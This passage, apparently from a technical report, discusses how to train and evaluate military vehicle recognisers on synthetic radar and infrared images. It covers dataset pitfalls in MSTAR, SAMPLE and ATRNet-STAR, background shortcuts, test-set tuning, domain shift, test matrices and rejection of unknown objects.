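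Images that look wrong can be better for training. When Rainey and colleagues trained networks on SAMPLE's unaltered synthetic images, the networks correctly classified between 11% and 26% of measured images. They then added so much noise to the synthetic images that they no longer resembled either the originals or the measured images, and accuracy rose to between 73% and 92%. Presumably the noise stopped the networks from relying on the background and on individual pixels.

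*Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (Mital, Malzard and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar finding for infrared images of vehicles. Adding synthetic images to a measured training set raised the detection score from 90.0% to 94.6%. The researchers then identified which parts of each vehicle the network relied on when it confused two of them. Making the surface of a synthetic civilian car more like the real one raised the score to 95.7%. Making the hot engine of a synthetic anti-aircraft vehicle much darker than it really is also gave 95.7%, because it kept the network from mistaking the engine for the hot exhaust of an armoured carrier. The two changes together gave 96.1%.

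Realism still has value, as the experiments with rough ground show. But people and networks use different features of an image, and only the network's errors count towards the requirement.

### How tuning to the test vehicles hides the gap

SAMPLE pairs each measured radar image with a synthetic image designed to match it. The synthetic images come from 3D models of the actual vehicles the radar recorded, adjusted using notes and photographs from the measurement campaign. The measured images were also shifted so that each vehicle sits exactly where it does in the synthetic version. This close matching suits a paired comparison, where a misplaced fuel barrel would only interfere. But it makes the collection a poor guide to performance in the field, because aligning the images requires already knowing which vehicle the measured one shows, which is what the recogniser is supposed to determine.

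In 2022 Camus and colleagues measured how much this help had raised scores. They tested the best published methods, which had reached 91% on SAMPLE, under slightly more realistic conditions, putting back the unshifted measured images and adding other versions of two of the vehicles. The top score fell to 49%. Randomly shifting the vehicles in the training images raised it to 66%. Even that figure probably overstates how well the methods work, because three quarters of the synthetic training images still matched the test vehicles.

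Scalian builds a competing simulator and would benefit from finding fault with SAMPLE. However, this test used only SAMPLE's synthetic images and public measurements, so the drop does not depend on the quality of Scalian's simulator.

The same researchers also tried the published methods on images made from 3D models from the internet. The lorry was 40 cm too long and lacked its front winch. The bulldozer's blade was raised when it should have been on the ground, and a log strapped to the anti-aircraft vehicle had the electrical properties of metal. Such mistakes seem likely whenever engineers have to reconstruct an opponent's vehicle from photographs. The best published method scored 27%, or 54% with the random shifts. Training ran smoothly, so a developer without measured images would have seen no warning.

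A developer can find out in advance how much errors in a 3D model matter. In *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*, Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) randomly moved the corners of a 3D model before simulating its radar images, and studied the effect on a recogniser. They used a test piece made of simple reflectors, which is much simpler than a tank. A tester could still ask the developer to do the same with its own target models, using errors as large as the uncertainty in its sources.

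Developers can also tune a simulation without changing a 3D model. Rainey and colleagues tried several noise levels and kept the one that scored best on measured images from the same collection as their later test images. A developer who tried nine kinds of ground and reported only the best would likewise be fitting the simulator to one field. The remedy is to finalize every setting before anyone scores the final measured images, and to record how many alternatives the developer tried.

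### Accreditation for a stated use

*Verification Validation and Accreditation*, an AcqNotes reference page on US defence purchasing, defines accreditation as the official certification that a simulator is acceptable "for a specific purpose". The general policy is in Instruction 5000.61, which DoD (2024) reissued that September. DoD published a separate manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), in December. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, requires the agency running a test to set its own criteria for accepting a simulator and to make its own assessment, tailored to the intended use. DOT&E must also agree to the plan before the agency carries it out.

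The simulator's intended use has to be stated because the same simulator can make both training images and test images, which have different requirements. In training images, heavy noise or an engine at the wrong temperature does no harm if the recogniser ends up more accurate. On test images, the recogniser has to make the same mistakes as it would on measured images, and equally often, or the test result will be wrong.

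Salsa appears much better suited to the first use. Camus and colleagues trained recognisers on all nine surfaces. These scored about 94% on synthetic test images and about 87% on the measured ones, even though the researchers had distorted the synthetic images to make them harder. A tester who relied on the synthetic score would have reported about half the true error rate.

DOT&E's rule covers simulators that support operational and live-fire tests, so it may not apply to one that only made training images. This matters little if the tester has measured images of every vehicle, because a bad simulator will show up in the final score anyway. If nobody has recorded a vehicle, its error rate has to be estimated from simulated images or extrapolated from other vehicles. Using simulated images makes the simulator part of the test evidence, and its accuracy is hardest to check for these unrecorded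 vehicles.

In the running example, an accreditation might accept the simulator for generating training images of the ten listed vehicles from the stated heights, on open ground, with ray patches no larger than 1 cm. It might explicitly exclude using the simulator to estimate how often the recogniser mistakes civilian vehicles for targets. If the developer later changed the ray spacing to save time, or wanted images of vehicles parked under trees, the tester would have to check the simulator again for that use.

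## Running a benchmark test on measured data

Accreditation covers only the simulator. To measure the recogniser's error rate, the tester runs a benchmark test, which scores the recogniser on a fixed set of labelled measured images under rules set beforehand. Researchers have run such tests on radar images of vehicles since the 1990s. Many of the published scores are too high, mostly because the test procedures were not strict enough.

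### The order of work

The tester first freezes the recogniser, so that the buyer receives exactly what was tested. In 2022 Camus and colleagues averaged the answers of ten networks, each applied to 20 slightly shifted copies of the test image. They trained 50 networks and tried a million ways of picking ten, which gave accuracies from 74.4% to 76.2% on measured MSTAR images. A developer who picked the ten after seeing these results could score almost a percentage point above the average without improving the recogniser. The frozen package therefore has to name the networks as well as contain their weights, and it should include the code that crops the images and the threshold for rejection.

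Next the tester assembles a sequestered test set of measured images that the developers have never had. The safest way is to record it after the freeze, because nobody can tune a recogniser to images that don't exist yet. If there is no money for new flights, the tester needs older recordings that someone outside the development team has kept back from the start. Public collections are unsuitable because everyone knows the test images in advance, which Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list among MSTAR's faults.

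It is better to set aside whole vehicles, whole sites and whole collection days for testing than to pool all the measured images and set aside a random 30%, although the random split is easier. A radar flying round a vehicle records many views that are only a degree or so apart, and Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, warns that these are near-duplicates. A random split puts them in both the development and test sets, so the network can score well by memorising the development images.

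Camus and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on which individual vehicles are in the training data. They trained a network on measured MSTAR images that included only one of the collection's three T-72 tanks, then tested it on all three. Accuracy averaged 93.4% on the tank used in training and 71.6% on the other two. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.7%. These results cover only two classes, but the lower figures are the relevant ones for a commander, because the vehicles in the field will not be the ones used in training.

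The split matters even when a developer trains only on synthetic images, because measurements can still shape the training set indirectly. For example, if an engineer corrected the 3D model of a lorry using photographs of one particular lorry, measured images of that lorry belong with the development data.

The tester then scores the recogniser only once. The test in the running example has up to a 5% chance of passing a recogniser whose true false alarm rate is just over 1%. If a developer submitted ten such recognisers and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a recogniser fails, the developer may study the errors and fix them, but the test images then become development data and the next attempt needs new ones.

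Finally, the tester reports the errors by class and by condition, with the number of images behind each figure. Camus and colleagues averaged 75% in 2022, but scored 96% on the 2S1, a self-propelled howitzer, and 48% on the BRDM-2, a scout car. The tester must also fix the rules for combining classes before scoring. In 2025, Camus and colleagues got 87.9% when they treated the T-62 and T-72 as separate classes, and 92.1% when they counted both as "main battle tank". Either figure could suit a particular weapon, but the choice should be based on the requirement.

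### The public collections

Three collections of measured radar images matter most for ground vehicles. The depression angle in the table is the angle below the horizontal at which the radar points.

| Collection | Vehicles | Standard training images | Standard test images | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR (1995) | 10 classes, 14 vehicles | 3,671 at 17° | 3,203 at 15° | grass, mostly at one site |
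| SAMPLE (2019) | 10 classes, one vehicle each | 806 pairs at 14° to 16° | 539 pairs at 17° | grass in the measured images |
| ATRNet-STAR (2025) | 40 civilian types | 68,091 at 15° to 60° | 29,284 at 15° to 60° | city, factory, woodland, sandstone, bare soil |

MSTAR's standard test breaks almost every rule above. The training set includes all 14 test vehicles, in the same state and on the same spot, seen from nearly the same compass directions and from two degrees higher. The test has 274 images each of a single bulldozer and a single lorry, so it provides very little evidence about civilian vehicles in general. Because many images show the same vehicle, the 3,203 test images amount to far fewer independent tests. Researchers also use harder tests at 30° and 45°, but usually with only three classes.

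SAMPLE covers only compass directions from 10° to 80°, so it leaves out views from straight ahead, behind and the side, which Camus and colleagues suspect are the hardest. In *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, its makers say they deliberately matched the 3D models closely to the test vehicles so that researchers could study the remaining differences. They suggested testing less exact models and harder surroundings later.

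*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset meant to replace MSTAR, which more than half of studies in the field still use. The team, at China's National University of Defense Technology, used a drone to image 40 types of car, bus, lorry and special vehicle in two radar bands, at a resolution of 12 to 15 cm compared with MSTAR's 30 cm. The vehicles sit off-centre in the images, and trees and buildings partly hide some of them. The published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. Shaya puts the number of distinct images in the public release at 97,375.

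ATRNet-STAR could supply the civilian confusers that MSTAR lacks, at least for a similar radar. However, it has no military vehicles, and the team recorded it in dry weather, mostly at night and in light winds. Its standard test is also weaker than its size suggests, because the images are split at random, with 70% going to training. The radar produced four images of each view, one for each combination of transmitted and received polarization, so about 97% of the test images would have at least one other image of the same view in the training set.

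Other researchers have recorded military vehicles in less controlled conditions. Liu and colleagues list a British collection by the firm QinetiQ, with off-centre vehicles and stronger background echoes, and a Chinese collection recorded in a national defence park. Neither is listed as openly available, so a tester who wants military vehicles in varied surroundings will probably have to pay for new measurements.

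### Scores after training on synthetic images alone

The best-known result on SAMPLE comes from Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), who combined several methods to keep a network from overfitting its training images. *IRASNet* (2024) presents a network designed to suppress the background. Camus and colleagues report that Delhommé and colleagues (2025), working on MSTAR, randomly varied the individual reflections in simulated signatures. The table lists these results alongside Camus and colleagues' own.

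| Year | Work | Synthetic training images | Measured test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Inkawhich and colleagues | SAMPLE | SAMPLE | almost 95% |
| 2022 | Camus and colleagues | MOCEM | MSTAR | 75% |
| 2024 | *IRASNet* | SAMPLE | SAMPLE | 97.4% |
| 2025 | Delhommé and colleagues | MOCEM | MSTAR | almost 71% |
| 2025 | Camus and colleagues | MOCEM and Salsa | MSTAR | 87.9% |
| 2026 | Camus and colleagues | Salsa, one type of ground | MSTAR | 86.4% |
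| 2026 | Camus and colleagues | Salsa, nine types of ground | MSTAR | 87% |

*IRASNet* has the best score in the last column, but it may not be the best choice for a buyer. Every score on SAMPLE is higher than every score on MSTAR, although the same radar campaign supplied vehicles for both. The most likely reason is the help that SAMPLE provides. The table doesn't show how *IRASNet* would perform with 3D models from the internet.

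The MSTAR scores are easier to compare because Camus and colleagues used the same 3,203 test images each time and never fitted their 3D models to the test vehicles. Their gain of about 12 points between 2022 and 2026 is probably largely real, and some of it comes from better simulation.

### The fall from 95% to 66%

In their 2025 and 2026 papers, Camus and colleagues write that the SAMPLE result of almost 95% drops to 66% in a slightly less favourable setting. They found this drop in their 2022 test, where they undid SAMPLE's alignment of the vehicles and added MSTAR images of two more T-72s and two more BMP-2s.

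The two percentages describe different recognisers. Inkawhich and colleagues got the 95% by averaging the answers of a group of networks. The 66% is the average score of single networks trained with an extra step that randomly shifted the synthetic images. Single networks trained with the same combination of methods originally scored 89.5%. Their score fell to 47.0% on the changed test images, and training with the random shifts raised it to 66.1%. The like-for-like fall is therefore more than 42 points, compared with the 29 usually quoted.

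Camus and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, but simple arithmetic limits how much of the fall in accuracy the added vehicles can explain. MSTAR has about 230 images of each added vehicle at the right depression angle, and roughly a fifth of them lie between 10° and 80°. These add about 180 images to the original 539 and make up a quarter of the new test set. If the networks had got every added image wrong but done as well as before on the others, they would still have scored 67%. They scored 47%, so their accuracy on the original vehicles must have fallen from 89.5% to 63% or less. For those vehicles, only the alignment had changed. Part of the fall could also come from differences between the two teams' training runs, because the 89.5% is Inkawhich and colleagues' own figure.

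A radar image shows mainly the side of the vehicle that faces the antenna, so software can't easily find the vehicle's true centre. In use, the detector decides where to crop the image, and the crop will often be a little off-centre. This misalignment makes recognition less accurate, and random shifts in training repair only some of the damage. The tester should therefore take the test images from the actual detector's output, or at least shift them by the errors the detector is known to make.

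### Backgrounds that give away the class

A recogniser can score well without using the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of every MSTAR image, leaving a 16-pixel border of ground, and trained a network on the result. It identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same type of network scored 99.1% on whole images.

The network may have learned to recognize the patch of ground under each vehicle, if that patch was the same in the training and test images. This seems likelier than the network relying on the vehicle's shadow. A vehicle 2.5 m tall casts a radar shadow about 9 m long at this angle, so a small mask might leave part of the shadow visible, but that doesn't seem to explain much because accuracy hardly changed when Shaya widened the blanked square from 64 to 96 pixels.

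In 2004, Schumacher and Rosenbach reported that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by using the ground shared by training and test images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes part of this effect to the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to that of its surroundings. The paper reports that varying this ratio at random made networks rely less on the background, though large networks still fitted its texture.

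ATRNet-STAR is a more varied collection, but it has not removed the shortcut. On its standard test, Shaya's network scored 90.8% with the whole image and 63.3% with the vehicle blanked out, where guessing gives 2.5%. The random split must contribute to the 63.3%, because it puts images of the same patch of ground in both the training and test sets.

Shaya then used a test with training images from the two simple scenes and test images from the three cluttered ones. Accuracy was 96.8% on new images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the cluttered scenes. When he removed the background from both training and test images, these scores became 94.7% and 30.8%. The background was therefore misleading the network, but it explains only a small part of the drop. Some ground remained in the images after the removal, since the visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle only about 45.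 Nearby walls and trees may also have changed or hidden the vehicles' signatures.

Two recognisers with the same score can differ in how much they depend on the background. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network that its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds. Both networks scored 99.1% on MSTAR, but with the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and the other network scored 73.3%. The results come from a single-author preprint that used one training recipe for each network, although Shaya has published the code and the difference appeared in all three repeat runs.

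A recogniser trained only on synthetic images cannot have learned MSTAR's particular patches of grass. Recognisers trained on measured images can learn them, and this shortcut raises their scores, making the synthetic-to-measured gap look wider than it is. In 2022, Camus and colleagues' synthetic training gave 77.2% on the T-72 and 80.2% on the BMP-2, compared with 71.6% and 67.7% from training on measured images of a different vehicle of the same class. Their synthetic method also used a newer network and more robust training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data. It is still a good reason not to treat 99% as the score that synthetic data ought to match.

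Recognisers trained partly on measured images still face the full risk of learning the background instead of the vehicle. Shaya recommends publishing scores for the background alone and the vehicle alone beside every accuracy figure, which takes two extra training runs. A tester with only a frozen recogniser can't retrain it, but can blank out the vehicles in the test images and check whether it still names the right classes. Blanking out the background is harder to interpret, because the resulting images look unlike anything in training, and that alone may cause errors. In a study by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, it cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%. The simplest protection is to measure every type of vehicle on the same parking spots, so that the ground carries no information about the class.

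### Choosing settings by their test score

A developer can also fit a recogniser to the test images without training on them, by choosing simulator settings according to test scores. One such setting is how brightly the ground reflects. In 2022 Camus and colleagues tried several values for it with a basic network, and accuracy on the MSTAR test images ranged from 25.5% to 43.1%. The best value was close to the real average brightness of MSTAR's ground, which a developer would not normally know. Choosing that value by its test score would have raised accuracy by over 17 points compared with the worst value, using information about that one field.

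They avoided having to choose a brightness value by varying brightness at random during training, along with noise and resolution. This gave 50.5%, better than any single value, and needed no test images. Training on all nine types of ground in 2026 follows the same idea. The averages for the nine rough surfaces used singly had a mean of 84.9%. The 86.4% in the table is for the best of them, so it overstates by about 1.5 points what a developer could expect from picking one without seeing test results. The 87% for all nine together isn't inflated in this way because it doesn't depend on picking a surface.

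Camus and colleagues also used MSTAR scores to help choose Salsa's ray spacing, but accuracy was almost the same at all the finer spacings, so this can't have raised the result much. A broader concern is that the team has reused the same 3,203 images in paper after paper and kept what worked, as every group that uses MSTAR does. The team's blind test on a second set of measurements only partly addresses this concern, because it was reported without numerical results.

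Developers need some measured images to check their choices, because synthetic images cannot show them when a choice hurts performance on measured data. A programme with few measured images should therefore divide them, by vehicle and site, into a development set that engineers may use as often as they like and a sequestered set for the final test. Camus and colleagues suggest that measurements are more useful for adjusting the simulator and validating the recogniser than for training, but the same images cannot be used for both adjustment and validation.

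### Synthetic test scores and measured ones

A synthetic test can understate a recogniser's error rate, which makes it a risky substitute when measured images are scarce. In the 2026 Salsa study, the synthetic test showed only about half the true error rate. Camus and colleagues simulated a counterpart for each of the 3,203 MSTAR test images, from the same angles, on each of nine types of ground. Recognisers trained on all nine types averaged 93.6% accuracy on the simulated images, ranging from 91.7% to 94.9% depending on the ground, compared with about 87% on the measured images.

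The researchers had made the synthetic test harder by generating new ground surfaces and adding small changes to each image, designed to mislead a network. Without these changes, the recognisers would presumably have scored higher. The researchers were free to set the strength of the changes, so they could have brought the synthetic score down to 87% with a stronger setting. That would not have made the test valid, because the recognisers could still have made their errors on different vehicles.

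The synthetic test also used the same ten 3D models as the training set, so in effect it tested the recogniser on the vehicles it had trained on. With measured images, testing on the training vehicles inflated the T-72 scores by more than 20 points.

The gap between synthetic and measured scores can change sign, so a tester can't correct every synthetic score by subtracting 6.6 points. In *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024) pasted simulated vehicles into measured landscapes and trained networks to find the vehicles but not name them. They kept separate landscapes for the test. By a lenient standard for locating the vehicle, the better network scored 88.1% on simulated vehicles and 91.4% on measured ones. By a stricter standard, the two scores were almost equal. Finding a vehicle is easier than naming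 it, and the measured landscapes in the training images probably helped.

In the running example, suppose the tester has measured images of nine vehicles but only synthetic images of the tenth, a civilian lorry. The average gap for the nine would be a poor estimate of the lorry's gap, since accuracy in the 2022 test ranged from 48% to 96% across classes. The tester should report the lorry's result separately, label it as synthetic, and list the lorry's false alarm rate on measured data as unknown.

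## Testing under conditions that differ from training

If every image in a benchmark shows dry grass, the error rate in snow is unknown. This gap is harder to notice in a test report than a missing result for one lorry, so testers have to deliberately test different conditions and measure the error rate under each one.

### Three kinds of domain shift

Known classes can look different from how they looked in training, which Rainey and colleagues call covariate shift. Their radar tests included 114 measured MSTAR images of two known vehicle classes seen from 30° above the horizontal, compared with 14° to 16° in the training images. From higher up, a vehicle's radar shadow is shorter and different surfaces face the antenna. Accuracy fell on these images. A tester needs measured images of known classes under the new condition to reveal this shift.

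Classes can also occur in different proportions in training and test data. In *Exploring Syn-to-Real Domain Adaptation for Military Target Detection*, Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained networks on computer-rendered colour images in which soldiers made up 20% of the labelled objects, and tested them on real photographs in which soldiers made up 62%.

A tester can estimate the effect of a change in the proportions of each class without new images, by reweighting the results for each class. Suppose the recogniser in the running example mistakes 1.4% of lorries and 0.2% of bulldozers for targets. A test with equal numbers of each gives a false alarm rate of 0.8%, within the 1% limit. On a road where 95% of the civilian vehicles are lorries and the rest are bulldozers, the rate is 1.34%, which exceeds the limit. The calculation assumes that lorries on the road look like the lorries in the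 test.

Finally, objects of unknown classes can appear, which Rainey and colleagues call semantic shift. A recogniser trained on ten vehicle classes will eventually encounter a combine harvester, and if it cannot reject the harvester as unknown, it will label it as one of the ten. A test set of only those classes can't reveal this error, however large it is, so the tester has to add objects from classes absent from the training data.

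### The US Air Force experiment

The best-known military example of domain shift is an experimental US Air Force program for detecting missiles. In 2021 Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported an account of it by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program first processed one sensor's recordings of a single surface-to-surface missile, taken at an oblique angle. It then processed recordings from a different sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

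The 90% is thus the program's own confidence, not a score from an earlier test. Simpson's wording could mean that the program's average confidence was 90% or that it was confident about nine answers in ten. Either way, its confidence did not indicate how accurate it was.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, though Defense One describes the change as a subtle tweak. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", which goes beyond Simpson's quoted remarks. Simpson also didn't identify the training data as synthetic in those remarks. The article mentions synthetic data separately, as something researchers use when real images are scarce. Simpson blamed the Air Force for feeding the program the wrong training data.

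Simpson's account doesn't give the number of images or the accuracy under the original conditions, so it is weak evidence about how large such failures usually are. It also doesn't show which change caused the failure. Two sensors, two angles and one or several missiles make eight combinations, and Simpson described two of them. Testing the old sensor on a single missile from the new angle would have shown how much the change of angle alone reduced accuracy.

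### Building a test matrix

A test matrix is a table of the conditions to test and the measured data available for each. The tester starts from a baseline close to the training conditions and changes one factor at a time. With six factors that have three possible values each, this takes 13 tests, while testing every combination would take 729.

Testing needs to extend to the limits of the operating conditions. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that published methods averaged 98.15% accuracy on MSTAR images taken at a depression angle of 30° and 76.32% at 45°. A tester who stopped at 30° would have concluded that the angle had little effect on accuracy.

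Tests that vary one factor at a time miss changes that cause errors only in combination. For example, a steep viewing angle shortens a vehicle's radar shadow, and a tree can hide some of its bright points. A recogniser that uses both cues might handle either change alone but fail when they occur together. The tester should therefore add the combinations that seem most likely to make a civilian vehicle look like a target. Choosing them is inevitably partly guesswork, and the tester should write down the reasons for each choice before seeing any results.

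Combining changes in test conditions before testing each one separately is a mistake, as a test in *Soft Segmented Randomization* illustrates. The researchers cut measured SAMPLE vehicles and their shadows out of the original images and pasted them into other measured landscapes, to test how well networks trained on synthetic images would cope with varied surroundings. All eight networks, when trained on unaltered synthetic images, scored higher on this test than on the paper's test with the original backgrounds. ResNet18, for example, rose from 52% to 80%. The new landscapes are unlikely to have made the task easier. But the pasted test also differed in using the same radar angles for training and testing, and in giving the networks 1,345 training images instead of 806, so the effect of the landscapes can't be isolated.

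Pasted images also need their own label in the matrix, because the vehicle keeps the reflections it had on its original ground. Researchers often imitate a partly hidden vehicle by setting part of the image to zero, but Liu and colleagues found that real obstructions look different. In their ATRNet-STAR recordings, buildings and roadside trees weaken a vehicle's echoes, and nearby trees add their own.

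Here is part of a matrix for the running example, with invented numbers.

| Condition | Change from baseline | Measured images of civilian vehicles | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry grass, open ground, radar at 15° | none | 800 | measured |
| Snow | ground | 250 | measured |
| Radar at 45° | angle | 300 | measured |
| Beside trees | surroundings | 120 | measured, less precisely |
| Beside trees, radar at 45° | surroundings and angle | none | unknown |
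| Beside trees, in snow | surroundings and ground | none | unknown |

Even large collections lack images for some combinations of target and conditions. ATRNet-STAR has all 40 of its vehicle types in the city, at the factory and on sandstone, but only 11 of them in woodland and on bare soil. It covers two radar bands, X and the higher-frequency Ku, but has no Ku-band images of the city. *SAR-GTR* (2025), a paper on a recognition method, lists the collection's seven official test settings. One of them changes the band, but it can't be used to test how that change affects recognition in a city.

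Liu and colleagues kept their vehicles a set distance apart and left out crowded places such as car parks. They also could not label some vehicles because too much of each was hidden. Their data therefore lacks the hardest cases, although it still appears to cover the conditions those cases belong to.

### What a tester may claim for an empty cell

For untested conditions, the tester can claim only that nobody has measured the error rate. Testers should list these conditions alongside any overall score, because readers will otherwise assume that the score covers them.

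A tester can add a prediction if the report labels it as a prediction and explains its basis. Measured results on both sides of an empty cell, such as at 30° and 60°, give some reason to expect a similar result at 45°. Predicting beyond the last measured value is much riskier, as the drop between 30° and 45° on MSTAR shows. Testers can also use a simulator to make predictions if its accreditation covers that use.

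One way to check such predictions is to treat a filled cell as if it were empty. Mital and colleagues did something close to this in their infrared study. Their measured training images showed vehicles only in two opposite 40-degree ranges of heading, and their measured test images showed them in the two ranges at right angles to those. Adding synthetic images of the missing headings raised the detection score by 4.6 points. The vehicle classes, range of distances and night-time setting stayed the same, so the test nearly isolated the effect of heading.

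The tester in the running example could do the same with the snow images, by using the simulator to predict the false alarm rate in snow before anyone scores the recogniser on them. If such predictions were accurate for several filled cells, a prediction for a neighbouring empty cell would deserve more trust. It would still be a prediction, so it should not count towards meeting the 1% limit.

### Training on rendered images, testing on photographs

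Developers who expect a domain shift can try to reduce its effect by adapting the recogniser with data from the conditions of use. Jeong and colleagues, who work at a South Korean university and the arms manufacturer LIG Nex1, tested how much this helps and how much labelling it requires. They used a game engine to render 5,996 images of artillery, drones, helicopters, soldiers, tanks and other vehicles in forests, parks and other settings. They also collected 774 real photographs from the web, using 600 for training and 174 for testing.

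The table reports mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a network finds more objects, draws more accurate boxes round them and makes fewer false detections. In the last column, looser boxes also count as correct.

| Real photographs used in training | Score | Score with looser boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 15.3 |
| Without labels (four methods) | 4.3 to 4.6 | 10.6 to 13.8 |
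| Semi-supervised, 5% supervision | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| Semi-supervised, 100% supervision | 6.2 | 18.9 |
| With the classes named but no boxes | 40.4 | 73.3 |
| With classes and boxes (three networks) | 27.3 to 56.2 | 50.4 to 84.5 |
| Real photographs only, no rendered images | 46.2 | 80.4 |

A network trained only on rendered images performed very poorly on photographs, scoring 2.9 on tanks. Jeong and colleagues report a score of 99.2 for synthetic-only training when the test images were also rendered. That score is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the same passage gives 88.8 for training on real photographs alone, while the table gives 46.2. The fairest estimate of the gap is the difference of about 40 points between the table's first and last rows, which used the same type of network.

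Adding unlabeled photographs did not help, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the four methods, which started from random weights while the other networks were pretrained on everyday photographs. Oddly, more supervision lowered the semi-supervised score, which suggests that something other than a shortage of labels limited the method.

Naming the classes in each photograph made by far the biggest difference, but part of the gain may be an artefact. Jeong and colleagues took each class from a separate web collection and drew training and test photographs from the same six collections. A network could have learned the style of the tank collection as well as the look of tanks, much as radar networks learned the patches of grass in MSTAR images.

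The table also gives a rough estimate of what the rendered images added. The network in the last row scored 46.2 after training only on real photographs, while the same type of network scored 51.5 when it trained on rendered images first. When looser boxes were accepted, the scores were 80.4 and 80.1. Adding nearly 6,000 rendered images to 600 photographs thus made the boxes slightly more accurate but brought no other measurable improvement.

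These averages weight every class equally, although most of the objects in the test photographs were soldiers. The network that scored 51.5 overall scored only 29.1 on soldiers. Weighting each class by its number of objects would lower the overall score to about 40.

### Randomising parts of the image

Randomisation is an alternative to adaptation, which shows the network data from the conditions of use. The developer instead varies the synthetic images at random, for example by changing the simulated ground, so that the network cannot rely on details peculiar to the simulator.

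*Soft Segmented Randomization* applies this idea to finished synthetic radar images. It fits three bell curves to the distribution of pixel brightness in each image. The two darker curves describe mostly background and shadow, and the brightest mostly the strong reflections from the vehicle. The method adds random noise to the whole image, then shifts the average of the darker curves by up to 60% and their spread by up to 40%. It leaves the brightest curve unchanged because those reflections tend to appear in both synthetic and measured images. Finally, it adjusts the pixels to fit the new distribution. The method does not draw a sharp line between vehicle and background. When the researchers tried drawing one, every network did worse, perhaps because the line left unnatural edges in the image.

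Researchers trained eight types of network on synthetic SAMPLE images, tested them on measured images taken from a slightly different angle, and averaged the results of ten runs for each type.

| Synthetic training images | Accuracy of ResNet18 | Range over eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 52% | 36% to 79% |
| With noise | 62% | 56% to 86% |
| With noise and random contrast | 90% | 84% to 92% |
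| With the full method | 95% | 88% to 95% |

Simple contrast changes combined with noise account for most of the improvement, and the full method adds two to eight points, depending on the network. The tests on pasted landscapes gave similar results, from 88% to 94% with the full method. SAMPLE's 3D models closely match the test vehicles, which raises all of these scores, so a developer working from an opponent's photographs should expect lower scores.

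The researchers also tried randomisation on measured images, training networks on four MSTAR classes at a 17° depression angle and testing them at 30° with new backgrounds and a different T-72. Randomisation raised scores from 47–77% to 79–89%. The improvement under these difficult conditions is encouraging, but it is unclear from this test which of the three changes randomisation helped with.

### How adaptation uses up test data

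Developers cannot fairly test a recogniser on a measured image they used to adapt it, or on other images of the same vehicle on the same ground. This applies even if the image they used was unlabelled, because the network has still adjusted to what it shows.

Suppose an army has recorded five lorries at each of three sites, which makes 15 combinations of lorry and site. If the developers adapt the recogniser with three of the lorries at two of the sites, they use up six combinations. In another seven, either the lorry or the site is new, but not both. Only the remaining two have both a new lorry and a new site.

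In Jeong and colleagues' study, adaptation with labelled photographs turned a nearly useless network into a fairly good one, but it used more than three quarters of the photographs. The 174 left for testing contained only 28 pieces of artillery and 40 tanks.

Randomisation avoids this drawback only if developers choose its settings without measured data. *Soft Segmented Randomization* presents its method as needing no measured images for training. However, the paper tests five noise levels and several ranges for the shifts, and keeps the values that gave the best accuracy, apparently on the same measured images used for the final scores.

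The tester should choose which vehicles and sites to withhold from the developers before any adaptation starts. If that leaves the developers too little data to adapt the recogniser, the programme needs more measurements. After any adaptation, the tester has to run the whole test matrix again, because adjusting a recogniser to snow may make it worse on grass.

### Rejecting unknown objects

Testers need at least two numbers to score rejection: the share of unknown objects that the recogniser rejects and the share of known objects that it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold raises both. For a weapon, testers also need to know what happens to the unknown objects that the recogniser fails to reject.

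Suppose the tester in the running example shows the recogniser 500 images of buses, tractors and other civilian vehicles outside its ten classes. It rejects 430 (86%), labels 50 as lorries or bulldozers, and labels 20 as targets. The 50 errors do no harm here, since the weapon doesn't attack lorries or bulldozers. The other 20 are false alarms, a rate of 4%, which is four times the limit. The requirement covers civilian vehicles in general, so these false alarms should count against the recogniser even though the developers never promised it would recognise a bus.

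The simplest rejection method is to discard any answer with low confidence. The Air Force program shows the weakness of this method, because a program that assigns high confidence to its wrong answers will seldom reject them.

Rainey and colleagues' distance measure offers another way to reject unfamiliar images, by flagging those that lie far from the training images. They set the threshold so that about 1% of images resembling the training data would exceed it. In all four networks they examined, the method flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise. This test was very easy, because photographs of small objects look far less like military vehicles than civilian lorries do.

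The method also flagged between 82% and 96% of the familiar vehicles seen from 30°. The network with the most flagged images was the most accurate of the four on those vehicles, so rejecting every flagged image would have discarded many correct answers. The method cannot distinguish a new object from a known one seen under new conditions. That may be acceptable in a weapon, where rejection is the safer error, but the buyer should expect the weapon to miss many targets whenever conditions change.

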